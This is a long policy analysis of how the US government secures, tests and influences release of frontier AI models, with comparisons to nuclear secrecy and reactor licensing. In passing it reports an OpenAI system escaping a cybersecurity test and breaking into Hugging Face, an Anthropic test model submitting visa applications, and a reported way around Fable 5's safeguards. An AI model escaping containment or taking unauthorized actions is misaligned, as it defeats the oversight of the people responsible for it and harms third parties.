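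Other developers have published standards of a similar kind. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended protection from RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. In August 2025 xAI set a goal of preventing theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which excludes governments.

Government copies of a model may be better protected than commercial ones. According to Anthropic's February report, Claude Gov runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance. Its most capable version at the time was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company also sold through commercial clouds. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the underlying capabilities could target the commercial copy. Classified hosting therefore protects the military's prompts and documents much better than it protects the technology.

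### Breaches and outside assessments

No theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known. This is limited evidence of good security, because the most advanced intruders often stay undetected for years. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, after the company gave it to approved researchers.

Attackers have reached targets other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a work platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the problem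 from an outside tip and shut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get the weights or any customer data. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered distillation the main danger of such access. Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but its own monitoring had missed the intrusion.

Outsiders' estimates roughly match the companies' own claims. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at about SL3. IAPS's *After Mythos* is harsher and argues that most of them are vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* focuses on Anthropic's promise of protection against corporate espionage teams, which the essay reads as including teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also host Anthropic's models, and their employees may have physical access to the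 machines that run the weights. Whether Anthropic is keeping its promise therefore depends on the companies' safeguards, which outsiders cannot examine.

Anthropic has also kept some weaknesses confidential. It listed ten main controls in its August report but blacked out its caveats on six, without identifying which six. Withholding them is sensible if they would help someone steal the weights, but it leaves the public unable to judge the controls.

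### What the government has asked for and offered

Federal agencies have given AI developers a lot of security advice, but no general federal rule sets how well a developer must guard its weights. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 and has published guidance with the FBI and other agencies on protecting models and data. The FBI also investigates thefts such as Ding's, and the law punishes the thief.

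| Measure | What it does | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommends that agencies help developers guard against hackers and insiders, and that they write standards for high-security government data centers | No |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, and follow what they publish | Yes, but each company sets its own standard |
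| Defense authorization act for 2026, section 1513, December 2025 | Orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection of weights | Only through Pentagon contracts |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | Directs agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies | No |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Required a license before any foreign person could use two models | Yes, until the department lifted it after 18 days |

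The defense act could matter most in the long run. A supplier that secures a model for the Pentagon may find it cheaper to protect every copy of the model the same way. But a company can avoid the requirements by giving up defense work, which a leading developer can afford to do.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill of June 2025, would require the NSA to write an "AI security playbook" on defending advanced models from theft by foreign states. The NSA would also have to consider how the government might build such systems itself in a highly secure facility. The bill would not oblige any company to follow the playbook.

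Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats. The company's June 2026 framework would class any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic 2026). California's definition includes such a theft only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model without triggering that clause. Large companies can afford such duties more easily than new competitors can, but closing this gap would cost a developer very little unless someone stole its weights.

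### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so a software update to the same system will not remove them. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies described them as no immediate threat to the public. The new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, adopted to resist future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are not affected.

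The companies told the U.S. government first and have worked with it since, including "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They mentioned no legal duty to do so. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, the dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping others develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

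Officials spoke publicly before the companies did. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies reported that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The statements may differ only about timing, since a weakness can be serious before anyone is ready to exploit it.

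Withholding the details is reasonable here, at least for a while. The remedy is to move to the new standards, which an organization can start doing without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. Publishing the details would help attackers immediately, while replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming to make the move by the first half of 2027.

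But secrecy also has drawbacks. A hospital or bank that cannot replace everything at once does not know what to replace first, and independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. While the details stay secret, it could use the weaknesses for spying. Nothing public suggests that it has done so, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

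The companies doubt that secrecy can last. They pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The announcement may help those adversaries a little, since they can learn from it that there is something to find.

Cryptographers have accepted similar limits before. In 1981 an academic study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. The 2026 arrangement is also nominally voluntary, but two companies now hold results that university mathematicians might once have found and published.

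### From self-censorship to compartments

Nuclear secrecy also began with voluntary silence. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, but a French group under Frédéric Joliot published anyway. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee that screened papers submitted to scientific journals, and authors agreed to delay sensitive ones. Several papers on plutonium from 1941 appeared only in 1946. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

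The Army also restricted what scientists could tell each other. Under General Groves's rule of compartmentalization, each person was to know what the job required "and nothing else". This limited what one spy could steal, and Groves thought it also kept people focused on their work. Most employees at Oak Ridge did not know what their plant was making.

The rule could also be dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge stored enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, because secrecy had kept them and their managers from understanding the hazard. Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit from Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain the physics to the plant's staff.

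At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientists heard about problems across the laboratory, so someone stuck on one part of the bomb might get the answer from a colleague working on another. Groves disliked it as a security risk but let it continue. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He had worked on its design, so canceling the colloquium would probably not have prevented the worst of his espionage.

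AI companies have adopted a milder form of compartmentalization. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which lets staff discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues admitted to it. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The stated purpose was to prevent misuse and unauthorized actions by the model, rather than to keep it secret. Anthropic is also more open with its staff than Groves would have allowed. It removes sensitive passages from its public security roadmap but gives the full version to every full-time employee.

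### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime secrecy into permanent law. It defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. The AEC could release whatever it judged safe to publish, but everything else in those subjects was secret from the start. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Someone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

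Under ordinary classification, an official has to decide that a piece of information is secret, and the president's order on classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Restricted Data, by contrast, is defined by its subject, whoever the author is. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, with no clearance and no government money, could in principle break the law by showing it to a friend.

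Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) traces how Americans arrived at this rule and argued about it afterwards. Senator McMahon's bill originally had a section on the "dissemination" of information. The Senate committee rewrote it as a section on "control" after news broke in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. The scientists who had defeated the May–Johnson bill, partly because of its secrecy provisions, ended up with a law with very strict ones.

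The courts have barely tested the rule. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had relied on interviews and public sources. A federal judge blocked publication, despite the First Amendment's strong protection against such orders. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

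### What a similar law for AI would face

AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design regardless of who produces it. If a model worked out a new warhead design, the result would arguably be Restricted Data under that act. But a developer that finds a training method that doubles a model's ability may keep it as a trade secret or publish it. Someone who finds a new way to break a code generally has the same choice, although the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security.

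The closest the government has come to controlling the spread of model weights was an export rule issued in January 2025. The Commerce Department planned to require licenses for sending the weights of the most advanced models abroad, except for models whose weights anyone could download. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

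Congress would find it much harder to write a Restricted Data clause for AI than it did for the bomb. By 1946, nearly all the sensitive nuclear knowledge came from a government program that had kept it secret for years. Google researchers published the basic design of today's language models in 2017, and thousands of university and company scientists around the world have since built on it. A law against publishing "methods for training advanced models" would cover much of ordinary computer science. It also would not stop Chinese developers, who publicly release the weights of some of their best models.

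Free speech would be another obstacle. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as expression, most clearly in *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about encryption software. Courts have not settled whether model weights deserve the same protection. The government could argue that weights are more like a machine than an essay, since people do not read them. That argument would be harder to make about a research paper, and a ban on publishing one would raise the question that the *Progressive* case left open.

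A law much narrower than the 1946 clause might survive these objections. Congress could require security for the weights of closed models above a certain size, which are large files in known places, and leave published research alone. For specific discoveries such as the cryptographic weaknesses, it could require a temporary delay in publication, with review by a judge.

Stealing model weights would also give a rival more than stealing a bomb design did. Soviet engineers had the American plans but still needed reactors and plutonium, and they took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb. A state with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them, so it could use the model within days.

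## Government testing and influence over release

AI developers keep their model weights from nearly everyone, but they let government testers use many new models before the public can. At first, officials used this access mostly to learn what the models could do. In 2026, they also began to influence who could use a model and when. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest public model off the market for 19 days.

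### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

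The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with "reduced or removed safeguards". If a public model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, testers can't tell whether it is able to. Without the refusals, they can measure what a thief or a clever user might get out of the model.

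The agreements allow testing on classified systems, which some tests require because a good question about warhead design may itself contain secrets. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. They cover risks including nuclear, biological and cyber, and the weapons laboratories help build the nuclear tests.

Testing is voluntary, and no federal law requires a developer to sign an agreement, hand over a model or wait for the results. CAISI cannot veto a release, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that the reviews could affect how and when models reach the public. A company that gets an alarming result a week before launch has to fix the problem or be ready to explain later why it did not. NIST gave no example of a result that changed a release, so it is hard to judge how often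 this happens.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

Because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic released it in early April 2026 only to members of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity coalition the company had set up.

By mid-April the White House was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in federal agencies while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company as a security risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two weeks later the White House told Anthropic that it disagreed with the company's plan to give about 70 more organizations access, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, relaying an anonymous official's account to Bloomberg, gives the reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. The concern about computing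 power probably reflects a worry that new users would leave less capacity for the government.

Anthropic denied any shortage and said it was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The White House had no evident legal power to choose the company's American customers, but Anthropic discussed the list with officials anyway. It had good reasons to, because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court and had said publicly that the model was dangerous.

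### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

The executive order of June 2 turned this kind of bargaining into a procedure. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the NSA director in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public release comes after this limited release.

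Tech Policy Press recalls that officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs. The order rules out such an approval requirement, but developers who take part are still in a weak position. It contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out, and no deadlines for the government's answers. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that a developer can do little to contest the NSA's finding because the record behind it is classified.

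Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it issued the export-license letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 that was less capable and had stronger safeguards. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says Amazon had reportedly told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Coleman, 2026).

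Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the problem was serious. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It also said that the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence when it acted. If Anthropic's account of the testing is right, a developer can let officials test a model before release and still be ordered to suspend access to it days later.

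The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. The models' reported hacking ability gave the second ground some factual support, but that rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the letter covered foreigners everywhere. The department had also told companies, in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software on a remote server is not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such private letters are fairly routine for chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

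An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The department withdrew the letter while the suit was pending, so its claim of authority remained untested. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risks "now presented" by the two models. By then Anthropic had agreed to strengthen Fable 5's filters and to work with officials on security. Fable 5 came back on July 1, but Mythos 5 returned only to some American organizations.

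OpenAI was preparing its GPT-5.6 models during the same weeks. On June 26 it released them to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" and released the models to the public 13 days later. No one has identified anything that made the request legally binding, but a competitor had just lost its main new product with a weekend's notice or less, and a company in OpenAI's position would be reluctant to refuse.

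### The unpublished framework of August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and then declined to publish it. The order makes the tests and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it "to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would see the details.

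On August 4 officials went through the framework at the White House with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to it, while smaller developers were unhappy. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

A few of the framework's terms became known. Coleman reports that it excludes models that anyone can download and encourages companies to submit closed models close to public release. The exclusion is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a downloadable model once people have copied it, whereas a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model if testers miss something.

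In the same week, Senate Democrats attacked the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach", which they said was driving American companies to cheaper Chinese AI (Gioino, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), in Defense One, also covers their complaint, alongside the secret arrangements. The criticism that the approach was unfocused and ad hoc is fair, because within two months the government had announced a voluntary process, forced a product offline under a different law, and asked another company for a limited release before the process existed. The claim that this approach was driving companies to Chinese AI is weaker, because lower prices would attract customers to Chinese models anyway.

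The text was still unpublished by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether a developer may still share its models with foreign governments. That question matters to Britain, whose institute had tested Fable 5 before launch. "Licensing" overstates the framework alone, since a company can ignore it. The term fits the framework and the June letter together better, because companies now know what officials may do to a release they dislike.

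### The Super Intelligence Force

A review just before release would not have prevented the best-known accident of the summer. In July an OpenAI system escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own system as the attacker five days later.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with voluntary commitments on safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

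Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

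The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

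They warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems early. Clayton will share a working group on the accord with the national cyber director.

As an intelligence chief, Clayton can see what American agencies know about foreign AI programs and attempts to steal American models, and he can discuss the NSA's test results without anyone having to declassify them. But intelligence agencies habitually work in secret, and a group under him is less likely to publish its reasons than an ordinary regulator would be. Choosing an intelligence chief also gives risks involving foreign enemies priority over harms such as those to workers or consumers.

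Clayton's post gives him no power to license or fine AI companies. According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), his task force is concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. That approach may suit him, since he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can more usefully act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that broke its published promises might face a case even though the accord is voluntary. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments and expects more congressional oversight after the Democrats' gains in November.

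Michael's role is harder to defend. He wrote the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic from defense work, and Anthropic is now supposed to tell him promptly when its models misbehave. A company will hesitate to report a failure to an official who may use the report against it. Early warning would work better if the reports went to an office that buys nothing from the developers.

### What the developers have asked for

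Some developers want the government to have more formal power. In its June statement, Anthropic protested the loss of Fable 5 but said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

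Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Sacks has a point about cost, because Anthropic already employs people to write risk assessments and deal with outside testers, and a newcomer would have to hire them. But Amodei's plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking commercial advantage would be unlikely to want. There is better evidence for the same charge against the existing framework, because three large companies commented on a draft that their smaller competitors could not read. A published law that applied only above a high threshold would reduce both problems.

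### One model's path from training to release

Suppose an American developer finishes training a closed model in December 2026, the model is unusually good at hacking, and the developer cooperates fully. The table shows what would happen between then and the model's public release.

| Stage | Can officials see it? | Can they delay it? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends and staff begin to use the model | Only if invited | No | No |
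| CAISI and other agencies test it | Yes, by agreement | Only if the developer waits for results | No |
| The NSA decides whether it is "covered" | Yes, if the developer submits it | In practice, since the order sets no deadline | No |
| The government has early access | Yes | Up to 30 days, by agreement | No |
| Trusted partners receive it | Yes | By objecting to partners, as with Mythos Preview | Not under the June order |
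| The public receives it | Yes | By requiring an export license | In effect, as with Fable 5 |

The government has the least power at the beginning, when a developer can use a new model internally for as long as it likes. The Hugging Face attack came from a system that was still being tested. Amodei's proposal would change the first row most, because it would give the government a say before and during training.

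The only way the government has shown it can stop a model is the export rule in the last row. The rule stops a model completely only if the developer can't check its users' nationality, because a developer that could would be able to keep serving American citizens. If a developer declined to cooperate, every earlier row would read "no", except for whatever officials learned from trusted partners or intelligence work.

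### How the AEC licensed reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material, so no company could lawfully get reactor fuel without its approval, however good the company's design. In practice, the commission decided which reactors anyone could build.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if the commission licensed them. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating license to run it, and the commission could refuse either one. The government's own weapons plants needed no such license. The commission also owned the fuel for private reactors until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. CAISI and the NSA have neither form of control over commercial AI models. Private companies can train and release a model without a federal permit, and they own or rent the chips.

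Licensing did not make the AEC open or strict. In 1956 its safety advisers doubted there was yet enough evidence to show that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit could run there safely. The commission withheld their report from the public and issued the construction permit anyway. In 1957 Congress required the commission to publish such reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. Labor unions challenged the Detroit permit in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961.

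The unions lost, but they could cite a statute and challenge a permit. Anthropic's customer could likewise sue over Fable 5 because the Commerce Department had issued a legal order. A company that loses early access to a model because officials quietly objected to its name on a list would find it much harder to sue.

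## The nuclear weapons laboratories as partners of AI developers

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the laboratories to an energy research agency. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has overseen the weapons laboratories since 2000. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia now use commercial AI models in their research, and NNSA has used its classified knowledge to help Anthropic identify people who want a chatbot's help with a nuclear weapon.

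### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply Los Alamos with one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The model would run on a supercomputer called Venado, and Microsoft would take part in the work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). By late August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model on its 2,560 NVIDIA "superchips", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

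A copy of the weights is therefore on a computer inside a weapons laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory said from the start that the models would be installed on its Venado supercomputer, and a machine on a classified network could not send secret questions to OpenAI's commercial servers. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share Venado. OpenAI promised that some of its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety, but it is unclear whether they can see the questions or withdraw the model.

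OpenAI probably has less control over this copy than over the models it later offered the Pentagon through the cloud, unless the agreement gives it rights that neither side has mentioned.

OpenAI and Los Alamos also described the work differently. OpenAI listed disease, energy, cybersecurity, the power grid and basic physics before nuclear security, which it defined as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in that area. Los Alamos said it would use Venado to study how plutonium ages and to make sure guardrails against biological threats work. Plutonium slowly damages itself as it decays, and scientists have to determine without test explosions whether the aged metal would still work in a weapon.

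Research on aging warheads keeps existing bombs usable, which is closer to weapons work than OpenAI's wording suggests. The company's usage policy barred customers from developing weapons, so someone has to decide whether checking a forty-year-old warhead counts as weapons development. OpenAI's review is the obvious place to decide this, but the company has not made clear whether it or the laboratory makes the final decision.

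An installed copy also becomes outdated. OpenAI released the much newer GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026, but any replacement for o3 has to be installed on the classified network before it can be used there. In July 2026 NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build around NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips.

### How NNSA's secrets became a filter

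An AI company's own staff cannot judge whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the details that separate a working design from a failure are Restricted Data. An employee who compiled accurate answers to check the model's responses against might be committing a crime.

Anthropic sought help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency was testing the Claude 3 Sonnet model in a top-secret environment. There, the agency's experts could ask the model questions that Anthropic was not allowed to hear and assess its answers, which Anthropic could not evaluate.

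After a year of this, Anthropic and NNSA began building a classifier to separate harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran it on invented conversations and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels and suggested corrections. They then repeated the cycle. They used invented conversations because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats.

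In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct. About 73 percent of the test prompts must have been harmful, because the only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2).

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of making no errors on 80 of them. Dangerous conversations are also much rarer among real users than in the test. Suppose users hold 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear matters and ten dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the classifier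 would flag 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, the classifier raised some false alarms. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were trying dangerous prompts and did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but professional testers may write more obvious prompts than a patient adversary.

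The AI Now Institute relays a more basic objection from Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise security theater because a model that was never trained on nuclear secrets cannot leak them. Her point about leaks is fair, but it was stronger in 2025, before the cryptography findings of December 2026 suggested that a model may be able to work out some things that its training data did not contain. A bomb-maker with a good design would still lack the plutonium or enriched uranium, and the filter adds nothing to the safeguards on those materials.

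Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on this subject can be hazardous and promises expert review before any release. This caution is sensible, since an adversary could use a public list of warning signs to learn which words to avoid.

### The partnership after the 2026 dispute

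The laboratories were customers as well as advisers. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Livermore would offer Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, for work that included research on nuclear deterrence. When Trump banned the company's technology in February 2026, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore and the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory among the users.

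A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). FedScoop listed the national laboratories among the bodies that might be removing Claude. It is unclear what the review decided or whether NNSA still works on the classifier.

The legal obstacle has since shrunk, because court rulings in August and September left civilian departments such as Energy free to use Claude, but the political obstacle remains. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

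Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the government, because it owns the program and uses it on its own traffic. Updating the classifier is harder, because new kinds of questions may become dangerous as models improve, and only people with access to classified information can tell which. The Commerce Department's testing center offers another route to that expertise, since the weapons laboratories help build its nuclear tests. A ban on federal purchases of Claude was a poor reason to review work on the classifier, because the government benefits from it even if no federal employee uses the model.

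### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The order required the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one system, which it would use to train scientific models and run AI agents that propose and test hypotheses. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) calls this system "the world's most powerful scientific platform".

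In December 2025 the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as well as suppliers of chips and computing such as NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The agreements committed the developers to little, judging by Anthropic's account of its own agreement. Anthropic wrote that it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers, and that the partnership "has the potential to affect" work at all 17 national laboratories. The engineers would build agents for the department's most urgent problems and connect Claude to scientific instruments.

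Several agencies are contributing to the Genesis Mission's total of more than $5 billion (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). In October the Department of Energy gave 12 more advanced projects a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each, which helped bring the first year's count to 297 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) shows that universities lead at least half of the 12. Their subjects include enzymes, geothermal energy and particle physics, and much of the program therefore has no direct connection with weapons.

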